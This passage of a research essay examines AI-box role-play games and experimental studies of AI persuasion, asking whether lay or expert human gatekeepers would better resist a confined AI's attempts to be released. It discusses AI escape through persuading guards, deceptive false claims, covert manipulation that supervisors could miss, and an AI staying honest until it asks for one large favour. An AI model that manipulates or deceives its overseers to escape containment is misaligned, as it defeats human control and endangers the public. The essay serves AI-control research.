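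There have always been plenty of people who were sure they would never release the AI. In *AI box role plays*, a would-be guard who put his chance of losing well under 1% invited anyone to play against him. One person accepted but never appeared, although the guard repeatedly waited up until two in the morning over about two weeks. A reader of Datawitch's account offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could make him release the AI, and predicted that nobody would accept. We can't tell from these games whether people this confident are better or worse than average at resisting, because nobody has run comparable games with guards who had doubts.

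The players disagree about how well ordinary people would guard the AI. After their games, Alexei thought Tuxedage would beat the average person 80% of the time, and the anonymous guard thought 90%. DaemonicSigil guessed that his opponent's plan would work on 15% of LessWrong users and 20% of the general population. Several commenters expected ordinary people to do better than LessWrong users. One wondered whether LessWrong guards lose because they are "too capable of taking arguments seriously", and Heninger suspects the same. Another replied that ordinary people would have their own weak points.

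The only report of guards from outside the community is hearsay. A commenter on Tuxedage's wins remembered a blogger who had played a series of such games. One guard, a fundamentalist Christian who thought AI research immoral, refused to discuss release past a certain point, and all the other guards let the AI out. The commenter called this memory "extremely fallible" and could not find the source. If the story is accurate, it fits Heninger's idea that a simple conviction protects a guard, and it suggests that most lay people don't have one strong enough.

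It is also unclear what the early guards believed. Hal Finney, who read the mailing list where Yudkowsky announced his first results, asked why they had wanted to keep the AI confined. He proposed that third parties interview the guard in public before each game and suggest reasons for keeping the AI confined, so that a change of mind would mean more. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time.

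### Whether the guard wants to win

Someone who said he had been the guard in the third game, the staked one that Yudkowsky won, later wrote in a LessWrong discussion that he had gone in intending to be indifferent to the stake and wanting to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status. He thought this win had made Yudkowsky overconfident and led him to accept the two games he lost.

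If he is right, the same person might hold or give way depending on what they wanted from the game. Other players support him. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* claims never to have lost as a gatekeeper "because I play to win". Tuxedage admits he was wrong to expect his September guards to care more about the experience than the result. In five of the games in the table, the guard clearly stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars by giving way, and in four of those the guard held. Even in these games, the guards may have cared less about losing the money than the amounts suggest, since Tuxedage's September winnings were to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work on AI risk, and a guard from LessWrong might have been happy to fund it.

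Some guards may prefer to lose. A reader of Datawitch's account speculated that gatekeepers want the AI to get out so that people will take AI safety seriously. That motive would be common among people who worry about AI and rare in the general public. It would disappear in a real laboratory, where the same worry is a reason to refuse to release the AI. The games could therefore make safety-minded guards look weaker than they would be when guarding a real AI.

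Curiosity is harder to dismiss, because an expert would still feel it in the real job. A researcher who has spent years wondering what such a system might say has a reason to keep listening that a bored member of the public lacks. A laboratory could try to outweigh curiosity with pay and penalties for either kind of guard.

### Objections to the game

Critics complain most about the games' secrecy. In 2002 Yudkowsky explained that he did not publish transcripts because every reader would say they would not have been convinced. Without transcripts, critics point out, readers have to take the players' word for what happened. The guard might have accepted a private bribe, or agreed as a favour to say the AI had been released. *AI in a box*, a forum post about the first two games, says Yudkowsky probably kept to the rules, but mentions that a friend of the writer was very sceptical.

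Third-party checks answer part of this, as in the SoundLogic game and in the game with the anonymous guard, whose log Alexei read. A reader of Datawitch's account suggested going further by letting a trusted outsider tell the public a few facts, such as whether any real-world reward was given. Datawitch gives a different reason for secrecy, which is that the conversation would have gone differently if either player had expected an audience. That is surely true, but real gatekeepers would expect an audience too, because a laboratory would record and review their conversations. A guard who knows that colleagues will read every line has a reputation to protect.

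The rule that the gatekeeper must keep engaging with the AI player is a more serious flaw. A real guard who felt under pressure could leave the room, call a supervisor or have the system shut down, but the rules forbid all of these until the time is up. The gatekeeper can still refuse everything, but has no time to think away from the conversation. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to consider, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. When SoundLogic was later asked whether he stood by his decision to release the AI, he thought about it and said that he did not. A night's delay might have changed his decision, and a laboratory could require such a delay for any important request.

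The AI player's control over the story is directly relevant to the choice between lay and expert guards. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player reports what the inspection finds. The AI player may also declare that careful people built the system. Yudkowsky replies that the gatekeeper doesn't have to care about any of this and can still refuse to release the AI. Alexei was worried enough to negotiate control of the background facts, and afterwards he believed he would have lost under the original rules.

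Real experts are useful largely because they can check such claims. They can read the code, run a test the AI did not design, and notice when a harmless-looking request is dangerous. The game rules out the first two because the AI player can invent the results, and the third because a release obtained through trickery does not count. The games may therefore show how firm an expert is, but they cannot measure how much the expert's knowledge would help.

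The last common objection is that losing has no real consequences, since every guard knows that the prisoner is a person and that the world will be fine. Datawitch concedes that the stakes are lower but points out that the guard's task is also easier, because it lasts a few hours instead of a career of eight-hour shifts and the opponent is only human. Datawitch does not claim that these differences cancel out. If the players reported honestly, the games show that a forewarned, intelligent person can choose to release a prisoner over a text link, but they do not show how often this would happen in a laboratory.

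### Language models in place of the human player

A language model could now play the AI, so the games would no longer depend on a few gifted volunteers. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried this against human guards. The most similar experiments each lack an essential part of the game.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) comes closest in having real money at stake. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people taking a quiz, sometimes towards wrong answers that reduced their earnings. The model was more persuasive than the humans, though people complied less over repeated rounds once they had seen that it was unreliable. But the quiz takers were looking for answers and had no instructions to guard anything.

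In *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), language models play both guard and prisoner in a setup modelled on the 1971 Stanford prison experiment. A project called So Long Sucker tested models in a 1950 board game that players can win only by betraying one another. Its anonymous website reports that 605 people beat the models 88.4% of the time in 2026, although one model had been very successful at deceiving other models. Even if the figure is accurate, a player who expects betrayal from everyone is in a different position from a gatekeeper who has to approve some requests.

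### What a fair test would look like

No published game has compared lay guards with expert guards. Experimenters can't assign expertise at random, so a fair test would draw random samples from separate populations, such as adults on the electoral roll, AI researchers, and people with long records of guarding dangerous materials. The experimenters would then randomly assign each guard to an AI player and a set of conditions.

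Each guard would work a shift handling requests, some of which should be approved and others refused. Several of the harmful requests would be disguised as routine. A referee, not the AI player, would answer the guard's factual questions and report the results of any tests. Guards could postpone a decision or end a conversation. Their pay would depend on both approving and refusing requests correctly. It should also reflect their income, since Datawitch skipped the usual $20 stake because the sum meant nothing to a well-paid engineer. The results would give each group's rates of wrongful release and wrongful refusal.

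The same AI players would face all the groups without being told which was which. For a random half of the guards, the players would also receive a file on the guard's published writing and background. The difference between the halves would show how much a guard gains from being unknown, which is the main advantage of a late lottery. The existing games don't help here, because Datawitch gave in to a housemate but Alexei held out against an acquaintance who thought that knowing him would be an advantage. If each guard served several shifts, the experimenters could also learn whether a few people yield every time or everyone yields occasionally, and so whether rotating guards adds to the risk.

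Such a test would need far more games than enthusiasts have ever played. Suppose that 12% of lay guards and 23% of experts yield to open argument, as in the earlier invented example. The experimenters would need about 185 guards in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At two hours a game, that is 740 hours of play. Detecting a smaller difference, between 12% and 6%, would take about 355 guards in each group. People playing the AI would tire long before the end, and some would improve with practice, whereas a single version of a language model could play every game.

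The experimenters would have to register the design in advance and count every game, including abandoned ones. An ethics board would also have to limit the pressure on guards. Tuxedage's first guard called the experience emotionally wrecking, and Tuxedage felt disgusted by some of the tactics he had devised. These limits would make the guards look firmer than they would be against an unrestrained AI. The experimenters could partly allow for this by repeating the test with increasingly persuasive models and checking whether the groups' ranking stayed the same.

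## Experiments on how far AI can persuade ordinary people

Enthusiasts have played too few box games to show how easily an ordinary person can be persuaded to release an AI. Political scientists and psychologists have studied persuasion on a far larger scale, though seldom to learn about gatekeepers. Their studies of election campaigns suggest that people are very hard to persuade, while recent experiments with AI suggest that a 15-minute conversation can persuade them.

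### Campaigns that changed almost no votes

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) estimates how much campaign contact and advertising change Americans' choice of candidate. Across 40 field experiments, which test persuasion on real voters during real campaigns, the average effect in general elections was zero. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine more experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

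Although the average effect was zero, campaigns persuaded people in two uncommon situations, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a website on political research. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the other, the campaign contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but these early effects tended to fade.

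In a brief on the same findings, Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a group that canvasses voters, ran early experiments to find out which voters responded and then concentrated on them. In one state, this brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. A population that is hard to persuade on average can therefore contain groups that are quite easy to persuade, and a persuader who can search for them gains a lot. Drawing a new guard every day could help a confined AI find such people.

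The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), explains why mass persuasion often fails. He argues that people have mechanisms of "open vigilance", which weigh cues about a message. They guard people against harmful beliefs but let them change their minds when the evidence is good. On his account, people fall for quack medicine because a system that mostly works has failed, not because they are gullible in general. In the abstract of a talk at the University of New England, Mercier cites failures of mass persuasion from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns.

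If he is right, a lay gatekeeper already has a working defence, but it may not be enough to guard an AI. In Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a blogger agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests but is much less convinced that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. A guard needs the second claim to be true, since a single successful deception could release the AI.

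### Laypeople, champion debaters and AI on the same task

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators, and that one that took on professional debaters could not match their rhetoric. Their own results were very different. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments, in which persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. They registered all four designs before collecting data.

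In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The researchers did not reveal whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers counted only changes in ratings beyond that group's.

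| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in a major international competition, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
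| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They shifted the views of the people they tried to persuade by about 13 points across the three experiments, and by about 14 in the first two. A shift of that size would take someone from mild opposition at 40 to mild support at 53 or 54.

The researchers let the debaters choose the issues and paid them bonuses for doing well against the AI. Those who returned for coaching could practise against the system that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching improved their results by about one point, which could be chance. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI.

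The experts in this study were skilled at persuading, but nobody measured how well they resisted persuasion, so the study does not compare expert gatekeepers with lay ones. The winners of the tournament moved people about 50% further than random laypeople did. This hints that a laboratory might get better guards by testing candidates on the task itself rather than relying on a proxy such as a degree. The evidence is weak, though, because the winners also had more practice and much larger bonuses.

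A guard starts out opposed to release, so the persuadees who initially opposed their proposal are especially relevant. Of these, 48% ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. However, someone who moves from just below the midpoint to just above it can count as a convert, and few people have a duty to oppose a housing or tax policy the way a guard has a duty to oppose release.

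### Donations of real money

Hackenburg and colleagues used money in their fourth experiment because people give up nothing when they change a number on a scale. Each of 2,888 people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, or to an AI about something unrelated. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

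Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of that lead came from larger donations. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Releasing an AI is a yes-or-no decision, so the 6-point difference may be the better guide to how a guard would behave. A pound is also a very small stake, and people who give to a children's charity may be glad someone asked.

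### The volume of claims

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the AI's lead, so in the second experiment they limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed in some conversations. The restricted AI was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

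The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The experiment shows that length and speed together affect persuasion, but the evidence that the number of claims explains this effect is correlational. It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

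Experiments thus give some support to limiting a confined AI's answers, an idea researchers were already considering in 2012. But a limit of about 50 words every minute and a half is mild. It removed roughly 30% of the AI's effect, and the AI was still twice as persuasive as a random member of the public. A laboratory would need a far tighter limit to reduce the effect much further.

The persuadees were poor at spotting false claims. How many of a persuader's claims were false had almost no connection with whether the persuadee thought the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. These results fit poorly with Mercier's view that people filter information well, although a quarter of an hour with a stranger gives them little to judge by. The results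 also weaken the case for a lottery among the general public. Someone who knows the field might catch more of the false claims, but this study did not test that.

### What remained after several months

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 persuadees from the first three experiments, about two thirds of the original group, rate their attitudes again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, people got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

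The fading of the persuasive effect would not help a guard who had already released the AI. It could make a compulsory delay before release more useful, but a single measurement after several months cannot show how much of the effect is gone by the next day.

Other researchers have found that a correction can work much faster. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of their four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of these theories false, so on average the AI gained little or no advantage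 from arguing for the truth.

Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This favours a laboratory rule that, before acting on any important request, a guard must discuss it with someone who has not spoken to the AI. However, that colleague would need to know which claims were false, as the researchers did.

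Costello and colleagues also found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory, but roughly as good at debunking one. This is encouraging for ordinary chatbots, but a laboratory that confines an AI because it doubts the AI's loyalty can hardly depend on it to obey such an instruction.

### Who among the persuadees was easier to move

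Hackenburg and colleagues divided the people being persuaded into 49 subgroups, based on 14 demographic, political and psychological traits. The AI had a clear lead over human persuaders in 45 of them. Its lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). It was also much smaller among people who already leaned towards the proposal, perhaps because they had less room to move further towards it.

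These figures measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, so they don't show how well people resist the AI. That lead could be smaller among knowledgeable people because they are harder for anyone to persuade, or because they resist the AI no better than others but are more easily persuaded by humans. Only the first explanation would be a reason to prefer knowledgeable guards. Identifying the traits that predict resistance would take studies designed for that purpose.

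The people being persuaded had also all volunteered for paid online surveys. People who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger might react differently, and a lottery with compulsory service would select some of them.

### Choices against a person's own interest

The most relevant experiments are those in which people lost something by going along with the AI, because a wrongful release harms the guard as well as everyone else.

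In the quiz described earlier, from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people who answered alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer, and to 62.4% when a paid human did. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, accuracy fell by 17.5 points. Participants had a mild warning, since they knew that the input they received "may or may not be helpful", but Claude's arguments still led them to miss about one additional question in seven.

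Over the ten questions, participants became less willing to follow Claude when it was wrong, by about 1.6 percentage points a question, but showed no clear decline when it was right. For gatekeepers, this would mean fewer wrongful approvals without a matching rise in wrongful refusals. It suggests that practice against a misleading AI might be useful training. But people know the answers to some quiz questions, so they can catch the AI in a mistake. A guard may have few such chances, and an AI seeking one large favour could be honest until it asked for it.

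Quiz takers differed widely in how often they accepted misleading answers from Claude. The share they accepted had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, while chance alone would produce roughly 24, given that each person had about five such questions. The rest of the spread reflects real differences between people, though some of them may have known more of the answers.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people invented dilemmas with one good option and three harmful ones. In financial dilemmas, an assistant with a hidden aim led people to switch to a harmful option in about 61% of cases, compared with 28% for a neutral assistant (36% in the paper's abstract). In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with another person, the figures were 42% and 13%. Most participants rated the manipulative assistants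 as helpful. The study is small, and participants had nothing at stake, which may have made them careless.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote those books. The result was similar for all five AI models tested.

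When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, the figure fell to 40.7%, but the share of people who noticed any bias also fell, from 22% to 15%. A confined AI would face the same choice between pushing harder and staying unnoticed. Disguise worked less well than argument here, though still much better than the search page. The earlier model's assumption was that disguise would work far better than argument against a lay guard. However, the shoppers had no particular reason to refuse any book. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so many people who picked one may have been happy with it.

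These two studies give a rough sense of how much AI influence selecting guards could offset. In the earlier model, which used invented figures, hiring the top 1% of scorers on an imperfect test divided a guard's odds of yielding by about 2.2. Claude's misleading advice multiplied the odds of a wrong quiz answer by about 1.9, and the chatbot's open salesmanship multiplied the odds of picking a sponsored book by about 5.5 compared with search. Selection that effective would cancel an influence as strong as Claude's advice but leave much of one as strong as the chatbot's salesmanship.

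The broadest of these studies, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to discuss public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, while others read cards slanted the same way. On investments, people who talked to the AI changed their views more often than those who read the cards, and more of them staked part of a small bonus on the investments they chose. On supplements, the AI changed preferences only when instructed to manipulate, and it had no clear effect there on what people did with their money.

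The results therefore depended on the subject, and changing people's opinions did not always change their behaviour. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pooled the different conditions, so they can't show whether Indian participants were more or less susceptible to the AI or just answered differently in general. Either way, a laboratory should be cautious about choosing guards in one country based on evidence from another.

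Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in the policy conversations. These cues appeared in 30.3% of the AI's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal, yet the two versions were about equally effective in these conversations. A supervisor who watched a guard's conversations for obvious manipulation could therefore miss an AI that was persuading the guard without it.

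### Why the campaign and AI results differ

The campaign trials and the AI experiments measure different things, so their results contradict each other less than they seem to. A voter can throw away a leaflet or close the door on a canvasser. Participants in the AI experiments had agreed to take part for pay, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded those who failed an engagement check. The remaining participants gave 14 minutes of close attention, which the researchers admit would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

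The strength of people's existing views also differs. By a general election, most voters usually support one party and have heard plenty about both candidates. Few people have thought as much about a particular planning rule, and Costello and colleagues deliberately used theories their participants were unsure about. Moving from 45 to 58 on such a question is a smaller step than voting for the other party.

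Timing may explain much of the remaining difference. The AI experiments usually measure opinions again as soon as the conversation ends, whereas a campaign's effect has to last until election day. The AI's effect after several months was 1.9 points, which is not very far from the zero that Kalla and Broockman found.

A gatekeeper resembles both the participants in the AI experiments and voters in a campaign. Like the experiments, the job requires full attention, though for hours rather than minutes, and the AI's effect only needs to last until the guard acts. A guard could have a view on outright release as firm as any voter's, which ought to help them resist persuasion, but may have no view on whether the AI needs one more software package. The AI experiments are therefore a better guide to everyday permissions, while release may be closer to the campaign results.

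Longer service could make guards either easier or harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether an AI's influence would grow over repeated conversations. The quiz takers grew more resistant with each of their ten questions, but that may not hold for a guard, who might face ten thousand.

### A warning, and a duty to refuse

Unlike most participants in these experiments, gatekeepers would know that the AI might try to manipulate them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested how much that knowledge helps. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI tried to change people's political views. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that developers or users can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change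 in attitudes by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%).

The warning reduced the AI's effect by about two points on a 100-point scale, because the effect was modest to begin with. Telling people which way the AI would argue had no detectable further benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, which suggests it did not simply make them reject everything. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed, but if such a short text can halve the effect, proper training might achieve more.

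The e-book experiment is less encouraging about warnings. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning possibly had little effect because shoppers needed the chatbot to find a book, whereas someone with a political opinion can ignore an AI and lose nothing. If so, a warning would be most useful to a guard who only has to say no, and less useful to one who relies on the AI for useful work.

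Neither warning obliged participants to resist, so they could change their minds about housing or pick a sponsored novel without letting anyone down. A gatekeeper would have instructions to refuse unless certain conditions were met, and would have to explain any exception to a supervisor. Such obligations may matter a good deal, since guards in the box games with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake usually held out. The campaign trials and the persuasion experiments don't measure how much they matter, because the people in them had no obligation to resist.

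*LLM Wardens* (2026) comes closer to a gatekeeper's decision. It studies using a third party to oversee conversations in which an AI may be manipulating someone. In one scenario written for human participants, a coding assistant tries to get a user with no technical background to grant it access to their whole home directory, which their simple website project does not require. Like a gatekeeper, the user has real access to grant, but they want the website finished and have not been assigned to guard anything. In another of the paper's scenarios, a confined AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access.

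## Whether intelligence, expertise or training makes people harder to persuade

Selecting guards for resistance to persuasion works only if a laboratory can predict who will resist. The earlier selection model assumed a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and resistance, which was a guess. Intelligence and professional experience are the obvious qualities to look for, but either could plausibly make a guard easier to persuade. The most useful evidence comes from survey experiments on political opinions and from hospitals, where nurses sometimes have to decide whether to carry out a dangerous order.

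### Taking in a message and yielding to it

The social psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. A message can only change someone's mind if they take it in, and having taken it in, they still have to yield to it. So

chance of influence = chance of taking the message in × chance of yielding to it.

A trait such as intelligence can make people more likely to take in a message but less likely to yield to it. Suppose that people with little knowledge of a subject take in 30% of messages about it and yield to 80% of those. Their chance of being influenced by a message is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. For people with moderate knowledge the figures might be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and for experts 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. In this example, people with moderate knowledge are the easiest to influence because they know enough to follow the argument but too little to see its flaws.

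These numbers are invented, and the order of the groups changes with the difficulty of the message.

| Guard's knowledge | Yields once the message is clear | Ordinary message | Message explained until it is clear | Highly technical message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 1 × 0.8 = 80% | 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% |
| Moderate | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 1 × 0.6 = 60% | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% |
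| High | 20% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 1 × 0.2 = 20% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |

Heninger's suspicion that clever people make poor guards fits the last column, where hardly anyone else can follow the argument. But an AI talking with a guard can keep explaining until the guard understands, so failing to follow an argument at first protects the guard much less than it protects someone reading a leaflet. If the AI can choose how to put its case, the expert is the safest guard in this example, at 20% against 80% for the least knowledgeable.

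The expert's 20% is the weak point of the example. If Alexander is right that very clever people never learned to distrust a good argument, they might yield to 90% of the technical arguments they understand. Their chance of being influenced would then be 81%, the highest in the table. Under McGuire's formula, intelligence could make people easier or harder to persuade, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

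### Groups that move together

In a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that people's backgrounds make little difference to how much a persuasive message changes their views. He draws on 23 survey experiments in which some people saw such a message, for example a newspaper opinion piece, and others did not. Young and old people, men and women, Republicans and Democrats, and people with more and less education all moved toward the message's position by roughly similar amounts. The usual shift was small, around five percentage points.

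Coppock's opponents are psychologists and political scientists who believe in motivated reasoning, the theory that people bend new information to fit the conclusion they want. The strongest form of the theory predicts backlash, in which an argument against someone's view makes them hold it more firmly. Lord, Ross and Lepper claimed in 1979 to have shown something like this in the laboratory. Coppock replies that such claims rest on weak research designs, and that stronger designs reverse the conclusion. He accepts that backlash has probably happened somewhere, but none of his experiments found any. In the published version of the book, Coppock (2022) calls it "rare to nonexistent".

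If guards respond as Coppock's participants did, strong convictions would not make them resist an AI's arguments. A guard who detests the idea of release would move slightly towards it, much as an enthusiast would.

A guard who strongly opposes releasing the AI still has to be moved further before agreeing to it. The AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved people about 13 points on a 100-point scale. With a shift of that size, a guard whose support for release starts at 10 would end at 23 and keep refusing, while one who starts at 45 would end at 58 and might agree. A laboratory choosing guards should therefore care more about how opposed they are to release at the start than about their education or politics. Heninger prefers guards with simple, firm beliefs, and this is a different reason from his own to choose them, since they would start out more opposed. However, a guard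 who starts at 10 on every request will also refuse many good ones.

Repeated conversations can also wear down a guard who starts out firmly opposed. Coppock finds that between a third and a half of a message's effect remains after ten days. Suppose each day's conversation moves a guard five points, and each effect fades steadily to 40% after ten days. If the effects simply add up, the guard will have moved about 21 points after five days and 34 after ten. These experiments did not test whether repeated conversations add up like this, but if they do, short tours of duty would help even the most firmly opposed guards.

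### Policy professionals compared with an online sample

"Similar amounts" allows for some variation. Coppock says it would be trivially easy to disprove the claim that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, and he regards a difference between 3 points and 5 as politically unimportant. A difference of that size might still matter to a laboratory choosing between two guards.

In one experiment, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby compared 860 ordinary participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, with 518 policy professionals, including political staff, journalists and lawyers. Some participants in each group read an opinion piece by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, and all of them gave their views on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much more the readers favoured the tax than people who had not read the piece.

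| Party | Online workers | Policy professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 1.13 points | 0.52 points |
| Democrats | 0.54 points | 0.29 points |

Everyone moved towards the flat tax, as Coppock predicts, but the professionals moved only about half as far as online workers of the same party. With the two parties combined, the gap is about 0.4 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. This suggests that professional experience makes people harder to persuade, but it is far from proof.

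It's also unclear how expertise helps. Republican and Democratic professionals who had not read the article already disagreed by about 2.5 points, compared with a little over 1 point among the online workers. People who have argued about tax for years have heard most of the arguments before, so a senator's article adds little. That would make them harder to persuade about tax, but not about whether an AI needs a new software package. Familiarity with the arguments could also explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI had a smaller lead over human persuaders among people who knew the issue.

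Individuals may still differ in how persuadable they are. Each participant either read the article or did not, so nobody can know how far that person would have moved in the other condition. Two groups with the same average shift could each contain some people who never change their minds and others who agree with whatever they read last. Coppock's results count against choosing guards by party or education, but they leave open whether a laboratory could find resistant individuals by some other means.

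They also weaken one reason for mixing different sorts of people on a committee of guards. If a good argument pushes almost everyone the same way, the members will judge less independently of one another than their varied backgrounds suggest.

Baxter-King et al. (2025) compared the effects of endorsements and factual information during the Covid pandemic, in ten experiments with 85,191 people. Information, where it worked at all, moved supporters of both parties by similar amounts. Some endorsements divided people according to their opinion of the endorser, while others had no effect or backfired. Guards who admire different authorities are therefore less likely to all be persuaded by a claim that some respected person has approved a request. They may have no such advantage against a claim about the facts.

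### Warnings that make people give way

Training for gatekeepers would presumably begin with a warning that the AI is extraordinarily persuasive, but this could backfire. In *Forewarned and forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) review earlier research on warning people about persuasion and explain why a warning can make people either resist or give in. People who expect a very persuasive appeal may start agreeing before they hear it, because this hurts their self-esteem less than giving way later. People who become conscious of how they look to others may move towards the middle to seem open-minded. A warning is more likely to strengthen resistance when it makes people want to protect the view they already hold.

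In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a short warning that told people what to look out for roughly halved an AI's effect. A guard who hears only that no human can withstand a superhuman mind doesn't learn what to look out for, and might reasonably see no point in resisting. AI safety researchers have been reading versions of that claim since 2002. Nobody appears to have tested whether it makes them worse guards, but a laboratory could easily try both kinds of briefing on its candidates.

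Researchers may also be easier to persuade because they want to seem open-minded, since their colleagues tend to admire people who change their minds. Whether reviewing a guard's conversations makes the guard firmer therefore depends on what the reviewers admire. If they see a flat refusal as a failure of imagination, the guard may concede something to please them.

Correcting a guard afterwards seems less risky. Coppock cites Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who tested more than fifty factual corrections of misinformation and found no backlash. So a colleague who correctly tells a guard that the AI has misled them is unlikely to make matters worse.

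### Nurses and an improper order

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published an experiment on people with a professional duty, which respondents to political surveys don't have. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reviews it along with later studies. A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

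Hospital rules forbade giving medication on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. The nurses had several good reasons to refuse, none of which required specialist knowledge. Even so, 21 of the 22 set out to give the drug, which was actually a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them.

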